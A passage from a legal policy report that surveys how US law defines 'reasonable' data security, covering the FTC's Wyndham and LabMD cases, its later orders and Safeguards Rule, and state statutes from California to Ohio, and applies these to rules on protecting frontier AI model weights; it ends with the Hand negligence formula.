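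The court readily concluded that Section 45(n) satisfied due process. It called the section "far from precise" but found that companies could tell from it to expect a cost-benefit analysis. It accepted that some borderline cases would be hard to predict and held that due process does not entitle companies to a law that settles every close case in advance.

Wyndham's case was not close in any event. The FTC alleged that it had no firewall at critical points and no encryption for certain files, rather than weak versions of either. The court thought the risk of liability should have been "painfully clear" after the second attack. The 2007 booklet had also advised against many of the alleged practices, and every allegation against CardSystems had a close counterpart in the complaint against Wyndham. The judges conceded that it might be unfair to expect companies in 2008 to read FTC complaints,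 but Wyndham had not claimed to be unaware of them.

The Wyndham ruling protects a reasonableness standard from vagueness challenges mainly when a company has done almost nothing to secure its systems. A frontier developer that let any employee download its weights unmonitored could hardly claim it had no warning that this was unreasonable. The ruling is much less useful to a developer that has installed most of the sensible controls and wants to know whether it needs one more.

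The leading case on "reasonable" security also never produced a finding that Wyndham's security was unreasonable. The court assumed the FTC's allegations were true, as courts do at that stage, and the parties settled three and a half months later, in December 2015 (Fortune, 2015). According to Ropes & Gray's *Wyndham and FTC Agree to Consent Order Ending Data Security Breach Litigation* (2015), the settlement covered only payment-card data and required yearly assessments against specified security standards for such data. Wyndham also had to have an assessor certify whether it restricted traffic from its franchised hotels, the route the hackers had used.

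### LabMD and the order to be reasonable

LabMD was a small laboratory that tested samples for cancer. Around 2005, someone violated company policy by installing LimeWire, a program for sharing music and videos, on the billing manager's computer. The manager had marked her "My Documents" folder for sharing, which let any of the millions of people on the network browse it. Between July 2007 and May 2008, the folder held a 1,718-page file with the names, birth dates, Social Security numbers and test codes of 9,300 patients.

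Tiversa, a security company, downloaded the file in February 2008 and tried to sell LabMD its services, falsely claiming that the file was spreading across file-sharing networks. LabMD refused. Tiversa later arranged for the FTC to receive the file, and the agency issued a complaint in 2013. An administrative judge dismissed the complaint because the FTC had not proved that the lapse caused or was likely to cause substantial injury. The commissioners, who hear appeals from such judges, reversed his decision in 2016. They held that disclosing the medical file was itself a harm and ordered LabMD, by then out of business, to set up a new security programme and keep it for at least 20 years.

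The central clause of the FTC's order against LabMD required a programme "reasonably designed" to protect personal information, with "administrative, technical, and physical safeguards" appropriate to the company's size, its activities and the sensitivity of the data. SB 1047 later used almost the same phrase. The Eleventh Circuit assumed, without deciding, that LabMD's poor security had been unfair, but struck down the order because no court could enforce it.

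The judges reached this conclusion by imagining a later hearing. The FTC alleges that LabMD's programme lacks some measure, "x", and is therefore not reasonably designed. LabMD calls an expert who testifies that a reasonable programme doesn't need x, and the FTC calls an equally qualified expert who disagrees. The order never mentions x, so the judge has no basis for choosing between them. The FTC must prove a violation by clear and convincing evidence, so it loses. If the judge orders LabMD to install x anyway, he has rewritten the order at a hearing meant only to enforce it. The FTC can then return to demand y, and later z, until the court is in effect managing the company's security.

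The same problem could arise with weights. Suppose a court orders a developer to maintain "reasonable protections", and the state later complains that a single employee can approve exports of the weights. If one expert insists on two approvers and another thinks that thorough logging makes the second unnecessary, the judge can't use the order to decide between them. An order requiring two employees to approve every export would avoid the dispute.

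The court indicated that it would have accepted a narrow order requiring LabMD to prevent employees from installing unauthorised programs, if the FTC had complained only about LimeWire. That order would have been easy to enforce, but it would not have covered the laboratory's passwords or outdated operating systems. The FTC had asked for a general programme because it thought the security was bad throughout. To cover the same problems in an enforceable order, it would have had to write a long list of specific requirements.

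### Why both rulings can stand

Wyndham concerned how much notice a statute must give before a company becomes liable, while LabMD concerned how specific an order must be before a company faces penalties for disobeying it. A legislature can therefore require reasonable security in a statute, but whoever wins a case under that statute has to ask for a more specific order. *Appeals Court Curbs FTC's Enforcement of Security Standards* (2018), on Eric Goldman's blog, described LabMD as a fairly narrow decision about how orders must describe the conduct they forbid.

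Boshell, in *The LabMD Case and the Evolving Concept of "Reasonable Security"*, saw a wider threat to existing consent orders and to the FTC's ability to define reasonable security one case at a time. The threat to existing orders was real, since most of them used the clause that the court had rejected. The threat to case-by-case definition seems weaker, because the Eleventh Circuit itself described litigation as a proper way to establish that a practice is unfair. It objected that the FTC had not identified the practice precisely enough.

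The two courts disagree on whether consumer injury is enough to make a practice unfair. The Eleventh Circuit thought that the practice must also violate a well-established policy found in a statute, the common law or the Constitution. The Third Circuit quoted, with apparent approval, the FTC's 1980 policy statement, which treats consumer injury as sufficient "by itself". The disagreement did not affect the outcome of either case, because the Eleventh Circuit assumed that negligence law supplied the necessary policy.

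An attorney general enforcing SB 1047 would probably have faced the LabMD problem only after winning on liability. The bill's one-sentence duty could have supported a finding that a developer's security was inadequate, but the judge would then have needed to know which measures to order. The developer's own protocol or the state's official guidance might have supplied them. Under a law with neither, the attorney general would have to draft a list of controls during the lawsuit.

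### Orders before and after LabMD

The FTC held a hearing on data security in December 2018 and issued seven orders with revised terms in 2019, covering companies as different as the credit bureau Equifax and i-Dressup, a children's games site, according to Law Street Media's *New FTC Data Security Orders Provide Better Guidance and Protection*. Andrew Smith, then head of the FTC's consumer-protection bureau, explained the changes in *New and improved FTC data security orders* (2020). He wrote that the agency's orders had used fairly standard language since the early 2000s, typically requiring a comprehensive security programme and an outside assessment every two years.

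One of the seven companies, DealerBuilt, sold software to car dealers. The FTC alleged that an employee had attached a storage device to the company's network without securing it, leaving an opening for 18 months. A hacker used that opening to reach unencrypted data on about 12.5 million people. The table compares the resulting order with the one against LabMD.

| Clause | LabMD order (2016) | DealerBuilt order (2019) |
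|---|---|---|
| General duty | Maintain a programme "reasonably designed" to protect personal information | Maintain a comprehensive programme designed to protect personal information |
| Responsibility | Name an employee to coordinate the programme | Name a qualified employee, and give the board the written programme every year |
| Risk assessment | Identify material risks | Assess and document risks at least yearly and after any incident |
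| Safeguards | Adopt "reasonable safeguards" against the risks identified | Adopt safeguards against the risks identified, including staff training, network monitoring, database access controls, encryption of Social Security and financial account numbers, and a device inventory |
| Testing | Test or monitor regularly | Test at least yearly and after any incident |
| Outside assessment | Hire an independent assessor every two years | Hire an FTC-approved assessor every two years, who must identify the evidence for each conclusion |
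| Certification | None by senior managers | A senior manager certifies compliance to the FTC every year |

The safeguards clause changed most. Several of its items address failures at DealerBuilt. An inventory could have revealed the stray device, access controls could have blocked the hacker's connection, and encryption could have made the stolen files useless. In *The U.S. Federal Trade Commission Articulates a Strengthened Approach to Data Security Orders*, Ponziani (2020) likewise notes that the new orders require safeguards matched to the specific allegations. If DealerBuilt left Social Security numbers unencrypted, the FTC could prove a violation without a dispute between experts.

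However, the FTC kept the general duty to maintain a programme, and *New and improved*, a North Carolina law-journal post, asks whether the revised orders would survive another challenge. The listed items probably would, but a case based only on the general clause might fail for the same reason LabMD's order did. A court may not decide the question, because companies that sign consent orders give up the right to challenge them.

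The board and assessor clauses address another weakness, which is that a required outside assessment adds nothing if the assessor simply accepts management's word. Mondaq's *FTC Touts Refined Approach to Data Security Enforcement* lists greater accountability for assessors and more attention from boards among the key features of the 2019 orders. Illinois's new audits of frontier developers will also depend on auditors who don't simply accept management's word.

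The FTC still writes orders this way. In May 2025 it finalised one against GoDaddy, a large web-hosting company, after alleging that poor security had led to several breaches between 2019 and 2022. The agency said GoDaddy had failed to keep track of its computers and software updates, log security events properly, or separate its shared hosting servers from less secure systems. The order requires a comprehensive security programme with outside assessments every two years. It also requires specific measures, including multi-factor authentication for employees and contractors who can reach the hosting systems. GoDaddy must offer customers multi-factor authentication too, with at least one method that doesn't require a phone number.

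In 2012 the FTC objected to a password that was the same as the user name. By 2025 it was specifying methods of multi-factor authentication, although Congress had not changed the wording of the unfairness test. The agency could demand more as better tools became cheap, which a fixed list in a statute would not have allowed.

### Whether settlements make law

Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog, in *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (2014), argue that the FTC's settlements work much like the common law, the body of rules that judges build up case by case. Privacy lawyers study each complaint and order to advise clients, and the agency has been consistent enough for them to predict what it will object to. On this account, the general duty not to be unfair has gradually become more detailed, and a company can find out what "reasonable" means by reading past complaints and orders.

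Justin Hurwitz replied in *Data Security and the FTC's UnCommon Law* (2016) that this process lacks what makes common law legitimate. In a common-law case, two opponents test each other's arguments, and an impartial judge gives reasons that bind later courts. The FTC chooses whom to pursue and writes the complaint itself. The company may settle only because litigation would cost more than compliance, so the settlement is poor evidence that the FTC was right, and later defendants are left with untested allegations as guidance.

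Hurwitz has the better argument on the legal status of settlements. The Eleventh Circuit wrote that a practice becomes in effect an addendum to Section 5 once a tribunal has ruled it unfair, but a settlement involves no such ruling. Section 5 also lets the FTC seek penalties from companies that knowingly engage in a practice it has already condemned in an order against someone else, but Congress expressly excluded consent orders from that power. The Third Circuit agreed with Wyndham that consent orders were "of little use" for understanding what Section 5 specifically requires, since they contain no admission of liability and focus on what the company must do in the future.

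But the same court gave weight to the complaints. The commissioners vote on each one, so a company whose practices resemble those in a complaint has reason to think it might face one too. This reasoning is close to Solove and Hartzog's description of how companies and their lawyers behave, though it does not make the complaints precedent. The disagreement matters more to a company in court for not encrypting its files than to one still deciding whether to encrypt them.

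Defining "reasonable" security through settlements requires a steady supply of cases. The FTC brought more than 50 in about a decade and a half, against companies with broadly similar networks and failings. There are so few frontier developers that settlements over weight security would come too rarely to establish which practices are reasonable.

### The Safeguards Rule

The FTC's Safeguards Rule eventually listed required practices in advance for financial businesses other than banks, such as mortgage brokers, tax preparers and many car dealers. The agency adopted the rule in 2002 under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a 1999 law on financial services. The original text required a written security programme with administrative, technical and physical safeguards "appropriate" to the company's size, its activities and the sensitivity of its data. The FTC later used nearly the same words in its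 orders, including LabMD's.

The 2002 rule imposed a management-based duty. A company had to name someone to coordinate its security programme, identify foreseeable risks, design and test safeguards against them, oversee its suppliers, and adjust the programme as circumstances changed. The rule did not require encryption or any other particular technology. A mortgage broker with three employees could comply with a short plan and some locked cabinets, while a national lender needed far more.

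In 2021 the FTC kept this structure and added specific controls. Companies must now encrypt customer information in storage and when sending it over outside networks. They must require multi-factor authentication for anyone using their information systems, limit each user's access, log what users do, and keep an inventory of data and systems. They must normally dispose of customer information within two years of last using it to serve the customer. Unless they monitor their systems continuously, they must run a penetration test every year and scan for vulnerabilities every six months. A "qualified individual" must run the programme and report to the board in writing at least once a year.

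Several of these controls allow exceptions. A company that finds encryption infeasible may use an effective compensating control (a substitute that gives comparable protection) if the qualified individual reviews and approves it. That person may also approve in writing an at least reasonably equivalent alternative to multi-factor authentication. Businesses holding information on fewer than 5,000 consumers are exempt from some requirements, including the written risk assessment and the yearly report to the board. Companies still exercise judgement, but they now start from a named control and have to justify any departure from it. Under the 2002 rule, a company could leave encryption out of its plan and wait for the FTC to object.

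The FTC said it made the change mainly because breaches had become more frequent and more harmful since 2002, and because companies needed clearer guidance on matters such as access controls and encryption. It borrowed much of the text from New York's 2017 cybersecurity regulation for financial companies and from a model law written by state insurance regulators. A legislature writing rules for model weights would have no comparable regulation to copy.

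Two of the five commissioners, Noah Phillips and Christine Wilson, dissented. They argued that the record did not show that the flexible rule had failed, and that detailed requirements could push companies to spend limited money on meeting those requirements instead of on their most serious risks. They also worried about the cost to small businesses and objected to the FTC telling boards how to supervise security. When the FTC first proposed the changes in 2019, they had also argued that New York's regulation was too new for anyone to know whether it worked.

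Their concern about small businesses hardly applies to frontier developers, which can afford every control on the FTC's list. Their concern about misdirected effort is more relevant, because a developer's most serious risk may be one that the drafters never considered. The time it took to revise the rule is another difficulty. The FTC asked for comments on revising it in 2016, proposed amendments in 2019 and adopted them in 2021. It then postponed the deadline for most of the new controls to June 2023, partly because companies could not find enough qualified security staff.

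## How do state data-protection laws define reasonable security?

Like the FTC, the states have had to decide how much detail to put into a duty of reasonable security. California's main statute does not define the term, while New York's financial regulator requires many specific measures, including multi-factor authentication and yearly penetration tests. Ohio and Texas instead protect companies that follow a recognised security standard from some of the consequences of a lawsuit.

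A simple theft shows how much the wording of these laws matters. Suppose an employee leaves a work laptop in a car overnight and a thief takes it. The laptop holds the names and Social Security numbers of 10,000 customers, and the company never encrypted it.

### California's undefined duty

The California legislature passed the state's basic data-security law, section 1798.81.5 of the Civil Code, in 2004. It requires businesses that hold personal information about Californians to maintain "reasonable security procedures and practices appropriate to the nature of the information". The text in Justia's *2023 California Code* (2023) lists the protected information in detail, including genetic data and images of the retina, but does not name any technical measure that a business must take. It is therefore open to argument whether a business must, for example, encrypt a laptop that holds this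 information.

The law encourages encryption indirectly. A name and a Social Security number count as protected information only if the business has left at least one of them readable, so the duty doesn't cover them if the business encrypts both.

Since 2020, section 1798.150 of the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) has let consumers sue over breaches. Each person can recover $100 to $750 per incident, or their actual loss if greater, according to the text published by FindLaw. The state adjusts these amounts for inflation, and *Key updates to CCPA fines and penalties for 2025* (Cole and Ocampo, 2025) gives the new range as $107 to $799. The owner of the stolen laptop could owe its 10,000 customers between $1.07 million and $7.99 million, even if none of them lost any money. *CCPA Could Reset Data Breach* (Alston & Bird, 2019) called the CCPA the first American law to set fixed damages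 for data-security incidents.

The customers would still have to show that the theft resulted from unreasonable security. A judge would then choose a figure within the range, based on factors such as how serious and wilful the company's misconduct was, how long it lasted and how much money the company has. Customers who want the fixed damages must first give the company 30 days' written notice, and a company that cures the violation in that time does not have to pay those damages. But under the statute, improving security after a breach does not cure that breach, so the company could not avoid the damages by encrypting its other laptops afterwards.

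The penalty for a violation is therefore much clearer than the duty. In Alston & Bird's view, the duty essentially writes ordinary negligence claims into a statute, which leaves judges to decide case by case what it requires.

### The Attorney General's twenty controls

In February 2016, Kamala Harris, then California's attorney general, tried to specify what reasonable security requires. Her office had received reports of 657 breaches over four years, involving more than 49 million records. The California Department of Justice's *California Data Breach Report* (2016) recommended 20 controls published by the Center for Internet Security (CIS), a non-profit, as "a minimum level of information security" for anyone who holds personal information. According to the report, a business that did not implement all the controls relevant to its systems showed "a lack of reasonable security".

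The CIS Controls are a list of defences in order of priority. Federal agencies drew up the first version in 2008, and experts from government and industry have revised it since. The first control is an inventory of devices, because a business can't protect devices it doesn't know it has. Others cover patching, limits on administrators' accounts, malware defences and monitoring for sensitive data that leaves the network. Each control breaks down into smaller steps that a business can fit to its size. A small shop might count its computers by hand, while a large company uses software to find them. CIS has since regrouped the list into 18 controls.

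The report lists inventories and encryption as the controls that address stolen devices, and it treats such breaches as preventable. In the laptop case, a company with neither control would have fallen below the minimum.

But the report was not binding. It includes a notice that readers should not treat it as legal advice or state policy, and section 1798.81.5 gives the attorney general no power to define reasonable security by publishing a recommendation. Even the guidance planned under SB 1047 would have had more legal effect, because that bill required developers to consider it. Still, the report showed how the state's chief enforcer understood the law, and a company that ignored it took a risk. The FTC's 2007 booklet had played a similar role in the Wyndham case.

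Law firms objected to the report's method and content. Hogan Lovells' *Reasonable Security Becomes Reasonably Clear to the California Attorney General* called the report an attempt to "regulate-by-report" that set a bright-line rule. An article on JD Supra, *Cyber Security Impossible*, argued that the attorney general had made an aspirational goal the minimum standard, since the 20 controls contain more than 100 sub-controls and many organisations could not implement them all.

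The second criticism is partly unfair, because the report limited the duty to controls that apply to a business and let small firms adopt simpler versions. But those qualifications also make the rule less clear, since someone still has to decide which controls apply to a dental practice with six computers, and how thoroughly. The word "all" also causes a problem in private lawsuits. A company's failure to train its staff would not help the owners of the data on the stolen laptop unless it contributed to the theft.

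A 2019 California bill would have given technical standards legal force by defining reasonable security to include a programme that reasonably conformed to specified NIST standards (LegiPlex, 2019). The 2023 text of section 1798.81.5 contains no such definition.

### New York's fourteen examples

New York's SHIELD Act, signed in July 2019, starts from a similarly open duty and adds examples. A business with private information about New Yorkers must maintain "reasonable safeguards to protect the security, confidentiality and integrity of the private information". The statute (New York State Senate, *Data security protections*) treats a business as compliant if its security programme includes reasonable administrative, technical and physical safeguards "such as the following". *New York* (Bacon, La Marca and Xia, 2020) describes this as a non-exhaustive list of 14 safeguards.

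Six of the examples are administrative, such as naming someone to coordinate the programme, identifying foreseeable risks, training staff and choosing suppliers who can protect the data. Four are technical, such as assessing risks in network design and regularly testing important controls. Four are physical, such as detecting intrusions and disposing of data the business no longer needs.

Almost all of these are tasks for managers, so the list resembles the management-based duties described earlier more than enumerated controls. It does not mention encryption, passwords or multi-factor authentication. The requirement closest to a technical specification is to erase electronic media so that nobody can read or reconstruct the information. In the stolen laptop case, the questions under the Act are whether the company had assessed the risks of storing data on portable devices and what it did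 about them.

The statute is ambiguous about whether a business must do all 14 things. One that does them all reasonably has a strong claim to the statute's protection, but "such as" implies that they are only examples. A company that omitted two could argue that it had adopted others just as good. It would then be defending its choices much as it would under California's law, though with a better idea of what the state expected it to have considered.

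The Act treats companies as compliant if they are subject to, and comply with, certain stricter rules: federal financial or health-data rules, New York's own financial cybersecurity regulation, or other state and federal data-security rules. A hospital therefore does not need to run two programmes for the same records, but it loses this protection if it breaches the health rules.

The Act also relaxes the duty for small businesses, which need only safeguards appropriate to their size, their activities and the sensitivity of their data. A business is small if it meets any one of three tests: fewer than 50 employees, less than $3 million in yearly revenue for three years, or less than $5 million in assets. A company with 45 employees and billions of dollars would therefore qualify. This is a reason not to copy the definition into a law on AI developers, because a small staff can control a very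 expensive model.

Only New York's attorney general can enforce the SHIELD Act, by seeking court orders and civil penalties. Customers whose records are stolen cannot sue under it and would have to rely on other laws.

### Massachusetts and the technical minimum

Massachusetts went further a decade earlier with 201 CMR 17.00. The regulation took effect in March 2010 and requires anyone holding personal information about a state resident to maintain a written "comprehensive information security program." The safeguards must suit the size and type of the business, its resources, the amount of data it stores and the need for confidentiality.

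Much of the regulation concerns management. A business must put someone in charge, assess foreseeable risks, discipline employees who break the rules, cut off former employees' access, check its suppliers and review its measures at least once a year. To this the regulation adds a separate list for computer systems, which a business must follow "to the extent technically feasible":

- secure methods of identifying users, including a block after repeated failed logins
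- access only for people who need it, without factory-set passwords
- encryption of personal information sent over public networks or wirelessly
- reasonable monitoring for unauthorised use
- encryption of personal information on laptops and other portable devices
- reasonably up-to-date firewalls and security patches for systems connected to the internet
- reasonably up-to-date protection against malware
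- training for employees

Under the fifth item, the company broke the rule when it put the records on an unencrypted laptop, because encrypting a laptop is inexpensive and plainly feasible. The state would not need an expert to explain what a careful business would have done. The regulation's encryption items cover only portable devices and data in transit, so a dispute about an unencrypted server in a locked room would depend on the general duty to have an appropriate programme.

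In the regulation's full wording, five of the eight items still contain the word "reasonable" or "reasonably". A firewall must be "reasonably up-to-date", for example, but the regulation sets no deadline for installing patches. A fixed deadline might be too slow for an urgent flaw and needlessly fast for a trivial one, but without one, the parties can dispute what was reasonable whenever a company patches late. Massachusetts sued the credit bureau Equifax after its 2017 breach over a known software flaw that the company had left unpatched, and Equifax later settled.

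### New York's rules for financial companies

The most detailed of these state rules is 23 NYCRR 500, the 2017 regulation that the FTC drew on for its Safeguards Rule. New York's Department of Financial Services applies it to banks, insurers and other companies that it licenses. These companies have a general duty to maintain a cybersecurity programme, based on a risk assessment, that protects the "confidentiality, integrity and availability" of their information systems. The regulation also has specific requirements, including appointing a chief information security officer, running yearly penetration tests, limiting users' access, using encryption, having an incident-response plan and reporting serious incidents to the department within 72 hours.

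The department tightened the rules in November 2023 and phased in the changes over two years. Since November 2025, companies have generally had to use multi-factor authentication for anyone who accesses their information systems. They must also keep an inventory of those systems, with details such as each item's owner and location. If a company pays a ransom to hackers, it must tell the department within 24 hours and explain within 30 days why the payment was necessary.

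The largest companies, called "Class A" companies, must also commission independent audits, centralise their security logs and monitor individual devices for suspicious activity. A company is in Class A if it has at least $20 million in yearly revenue from New York business and either more than 2,000 employees or more than $1 billion in total revenue. This test adjusts duties to company size more sensibly than the SHIELD Act's does, because a wealthy company cannot avoid the extra duties by employing few people.

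Several controls allow exceptions if the security officer approves them in writing. A company may replace multi-factor authentication with a compensating control that is at least reasonably equivalent. It may also use a compensating control for stored data if encryption is infeasible, but since 2023 it has had to encrypt data sent over external networks. An insurer that lost the unencrypted laptop would therefore need to produce a written approval from before the theft and explain why it could not have encrypted the machine, and it would have little chance of doing so.

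Each year the company's highest-ranking executive and its security officer must either certify that the company materially complied during the previous year or acknowledge in writing where it did not. The company can face a separate allegation if the certificate is false. The 2023 amendments clarified that a single failure to meet an obligation counts as a violation.

The department used these powers against PayPal. In 2022 PayPal changed its systems to give more customers online access to their tax forms, which displayed their Social Security numbers. The engineers who made the change had not followed the company's procedures. Attackers logged in with stolen passwords and viewed the forms. The department found that PayPal had not used qualified staff for key cybersecurity functions or trained them adequately, and PayPal paid a $2 million penalty in January 2025. Although the regulation is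 unusually detailed, the case depended partly on judgements about whether staff were qualified and adequately trained.

The department will bring almost a decade of experience checking companies' security programmes to the RAISE Act, but the Act gives it no comparable list of controls to enforce against AI developers.

### Audits that describe security

California has added detail to its law while keeping the word "reasonable". In 2020, voters instructed the new California Privacy Protection Agency to require security audits of businesses whose use of personal data creates significant risk. The agency adopted its rules in July 2025, and they took effect on 1 January 2026 (California Privacy Protection Agency, *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology, and Insurance Regulations*).

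The rules cover businesses that earn at least half their revenue from selling or sharing personal information. They also cover businesses above the CCPA's revenue threshold ($26.625 million since 2025) that in a year handle the data of at least 250,000 consumers or households, or the sensitive data of at least 50,000 consumers. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) set the following timetable for first audits.

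| Annual revenue | First period audited | Report due |
|---|---|---|
| Over $100 million | January 2027 to January 2028 | 1 April 2028 |
| $50 million to $100 million | January 2028 to January 2029 | 1 April 2029 |
| Under $50 million | January 2029 to January 2030 | 1 April 2030 |

The auditor must judge whether the business's security programme suits its size, complexity and activities, given the state of the art and the cost of each component. Faegre Drinker's *Cybersecurity Audits Under the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA)* counts 18 components, which fall into five groups:

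- **Access:** authentication, and the management of accounts and permissions
- **Data:** encryption, inventories of data and systems, and schedules for keeping and deleting data
- **Systems:** secure configuration, vulnerability scans and penetration tests, logs, network monitoring, antivirus software, separation of networks, control of ports and services, and secure coding
- **People:** awareness of new threats, training, and oversight of suppliers
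- **Incidents:** response plans, and recovery after a disaster

None of the 18 components is mandatory for every business. The auditor must assess each component that he or she considers applicable, but the rules do not require the business to install it. A company without multi-factor authentication can complete its audit, receive a report that records the gap, and still comply with the audit rules.

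The agency first proposed stricter rules. According to its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*, after public comments it added the words "if applicable" to the list and delayed the first reports. It also removed "zero trust architecture", a design in which a network checks every request, even those from inside it. The agency dropped a requirement that boards of directors sign a certificate. Instead, an executive responsible for audit compliance must certify each year, under penalty of perjury, that the company completed the audit and did not try to influence the auditor's decisions.

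Lawyers disagree about what this list means for the older duty. *California adopts cybersecurity audit rule outlining 'reasonable' cybersecurity*, an opinion article published by the IAPP, argues that the list effectively states the agency's definition of reasonable security. Wyrick Robbins' *California's New CCPA Cybersecurity Audit Regulations* calls the audit a regulatory roadmap. But the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) stresses that the framework is explicitly non-prescriptive.

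Troutman Pepper Locke read the text correctly, but the difference may be small in practice because the audits will produce evidence. The rules forbid auditors to rely mainly on management's assertions, and both auditor and business must keep the relevant documents for at least five years. Ropes & Gray's *California's CCPA Cybersecurity Audit Rule Takes Effect* (2026) predicts that the reports will become key documents in investigations and lawsuits after cyberattacks. If the 2028 report noted that the company's laptops were unencrypted and a thief took one in 2029, the customers' lawyers could ask why nobody had acted, and it would not be enough for the company to answer that the rules had not required it to.

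The independence requirements are weaker than they first appear, because a business may use an internal auditor, who depends on it for a salary. That auditor must have no role in running the security programme and must report to an executive who isn't directly responsible for it.

### Safe harbours in Ohio and Texas

The New York and Massachusetts rules penalise companies that fall short, while Ohio's Data Protection Act, which took effect in November 2018, rewards businesses that follow a named standard. It gives them a *safe harbour*, meaning protection from some or all liability. To qualify, a business must create, maintain and comply with a written cybersecurity programme that "reasonably conforms" to one of several recognised frameworks.

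Ohio's statute lets a business choose among several frameworks, including NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, two of NIST's more technical publications, the federal government's security programme for cloud services, the CIS Controls and the international ISO 27000 family of standards. Businesses under federal health or financial rules can rely on those rules instead. A company that handles payment cards can use the card industry's standard, but only together with another framework on the list. When a framework's publisher revises it, the business generally has a year to adopt the changes, so the legislature does not need to amend the statute whenever security practice changes.

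If a breach leads to a lawsuit, a qualifying business has an affirmative defence to tort claims, such as negligence, that allege it failed to implement reasonable security. An affirmative defence defeats a claim even if the plaintiff proves every element of it, but the defendant has to establish the defence. The business whose laptop was stolen would therefore have to prove that it had a conforming programme and was following it. If the programme required encryption on laptops and nobody had enforced this, the defence would probably fail. A customer could still sue for breach of contract even if the defence succeeded.

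Ohio's law does not require anyone to adopt a framework, and the legislature declared that it was not setting a minimum standard. If sued, a company without a conforming programme defends itself under the ordinary law and may still persuade a court that its security was reasonable.

Texas adopted a narrower safe harbour in 2025. Senate Bill 2610, in force since September of that year, covers businesses with fewer than 250 employees and protects them only from exemplary damages, the extra sum a court may award to punish a defendant. Victims can still recover their actual losses. To qualify, a business with fewer than 20 employees needs simple measures such as password policies and staff training, one with 20 to 99 must meet the basic tier of the CIS Controls, and one with 100 or more must conform to a full recognised framework. As in Ohio, the business has to show that its security programme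 was in place when the breach happened.

The reward for compliance varies by state. Connecticut's 2021 law also bars only punitive damages, while Utah's law of the same year offers defences closer to Ohio's. Utah denies these defences to a business that knew of a threat, did not act within a reasonable time and then suffered a breach from that threat.

Critics object that safe harbours reward paperwork. A company can buy a template and match each paragraph to a NIST heading, but many of the headings describe goals without specifying how strong a control must be. NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, for example, has no pass mark, so two companies could both claim to conform to it even if only one could stop a competent attacker.

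Supporters can reply that Ohio requires a business to comply with its written programme and puts the burden of proof on the business. The business would have to produce logs, test results and records of repairs, which it could not do if the programme existed only on paper. This answers the complaint about sham programmes, but it is much less convincing when a company has faithfully followed a weak programme. The court must then decide whether the programme "reasonably conforms" to the framework, which reopens the dispute about reasonableness. Utah's exception for known threats deals with part of this problem, since a company that ignored a specific warning cannot rely on a conforming plan.

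Courts have done little to resolve the issue. Eight years after Ohio's law took effect, they have issued no leading ruling on what "reasonably conforms" requires. One likely reason is that the defence depends on detailed evidence about a company's systems, which judges rarely examine before trial, and most data-breach class actions are dismissed or settled before then. Safe harbours may influence those settlements, but the parties negotiate privately and don't publicly explain which programmes were good enough.

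### How far the laws agree

William McGeveran, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, argued in *The Duty of Data Security* (2019) that these laws differ less than they seem to. He compared data-security regimes from legislatures, regulators and private bodies and found that they converged on a similar duty despite their different wording. In his view, a company that assesses its risks and responds sensibly will satisfy most of the regimes at once, and people exaggerate when they complain that nobody knows what the law requires.

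The laws described here allow a rough test of that finding.

| Requirement | California, section 1798.81.5 | SHIELD Act | Massachusetts | New York financial rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person in charge | Not mentioned | Listed example | Required | Required |
| Risk assessment | Not mentioned | Listed example | Required | Required, with yearly review |
| Duties for suppliers | Required by contract | Listed example | Required | Required |
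| Testing or review | Not mentioned | Listed example | Monitoring and yearly review | Yearly penetration test |
| Encryption | Encourages it by exempting encrypted data | Not mentioned | On portable devices and in transit | In storage and in transit, with exceptions |
| Multi-factor authentication | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Required, with exceptions |

McGeveran's finding holds up well in the first four rows. Apart from California's statute, which gives almost no detail, all these laws call for a company to put someone in charge of security, identify its risks, control its suppliers and check that its measures work. The California Department of Justice observed in 2016 that security laws generally require the same basic process, and it interpreted California's own duty that way. The finding fits the last two rows much less well. Only the financial rules require multi-factor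 authentication, and a company could satisfy the listed examples in the SHIELD Act without encrypting a particular server.

Copying may explain much of the agreement among state laws. The phrase "administrative, technical and physical safeguards" appears in the federal financial rules of the early 2000s and later in the laws of Massachusetts, New York and Ohio. If states borrowed from the same source, their agreement is weak evidence that each independently found the best approach.

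The laws also push companies towards a common standard, even where their wording differs. Section 1798.81.5 treats a business as compliant if it follows another state or federal law that protects the information better, but only on the subjects that law covers. The SHIELD Act has a similar provision for regulated companies. A business operating in several states will often find it easier to meet the strictest rule everywhere than to run separate programmes. The law firm Lewis Brisbois' *California Information Security Standards Summary* therefore recommends following the Massachusetts standard to satisfy California's duty of reasonable security, which California law does not define.

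A company designing its security in advance can therefore treat these laws as imposing roughly the same duty and follow the most detailed one. The differences matter more after a breach. If an unencrypted laptop is stolen, for example, the Massachusetts regulation and New York's financial rules largely settle whether the company should have encrypted it. Under California's statute and the SHIELD Act, the company could still call an expert to argue that its other precautions were enough.

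## How do courts decide whether security was reasonable?

Suppose the customers whose records were on the stolen laptop take its owner to trial in California, and two experts disagree about encryption. To settle such disputes, American courts mostly rely on negligence law, comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it would probably have prevented and looking at what others in the same business do. Few consumer data-breach cases get far enough for a court to do either. Some of the most detailed rulings on security come from disputes between banks and their business customers over stolen money.

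### The Hand formula

In January 1944 the barge *Anna C* was docked at a pier in New York harbour with a cargo of flour. Men from a tug moving other barges nearby checked the *Anna C*'s mooring lines and cast off a line that was in their way. Six barges soon broke loose, and the *Anna C* drifted into a tanker, whose propeller tore a hole in the barge. Two tugs with pumps could have kept it afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak because the bargee, the man employed to look after the barge, had gone ashore the previous afternoon.

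The barge's owner wanted compensation, and the other companies replied that it should bear part of the loss itself because its bargee was absent. In the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), Judge Learned Hand wrote that an owner's duty depends on three variables: the probability *P* that the barge will break away, the gravity *L* of the resulting injury, and the burden *B* of adequate precautions. The owner is liable if it did not take the precautions and

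*B* < *P* × *L*.

Suppose a bargee costs $20 a day and eliminates a 1-in-1,000 chance each day of a $50,000 loss. Without him, the expected loss is $50 a day, which is more than he costs, so leaving the barge unattended is negligent. In a quiet harbour where the chance is 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is only $5 a day, and the owner can leave the barge unattended without being negligent.

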